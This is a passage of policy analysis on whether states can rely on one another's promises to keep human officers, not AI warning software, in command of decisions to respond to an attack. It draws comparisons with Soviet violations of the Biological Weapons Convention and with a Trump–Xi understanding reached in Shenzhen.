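The toxins decision also supports a promise that covers more than the final order, because letting AI judge whether an attack is real could easily hide its forbidden use in ordering a response. But the Army had almost no use for toxins, whereas warning software may be useful. It might recognise a false alarm that a tired officer would believe, so banning it could make war more likely. A promise that officers will also judge the warning from their own evidence, with time to do so, would answer much of this objection, though not in a crisis where the missiles seem to be minutes away.

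The Soviet record is a strong reason not to rely on a rival's unverified promise about something its armed forces want, such as speed in choosing targets or running a large conventional campaign. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen depends on such promises. Its defenders can fairly reply that the Biological Weapons Convention was worth having even though the Soviet Union broke it, partly because it gave other governments grounds to complain. But the Shenzhen understanding is too vague to provide such grounds until the two leaders write down what each has promised.

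A promise to keep people in command only while the rival does is even weaker, because neither side could tell when the other had stopped. A government might still reasonably make one, since it could return to automated decisions much faster than the United States could have rebuilt its biological weapons plant at Pine Bluff. But in a crisis, each side would know that the other could also return to them quickly, and might switch first.
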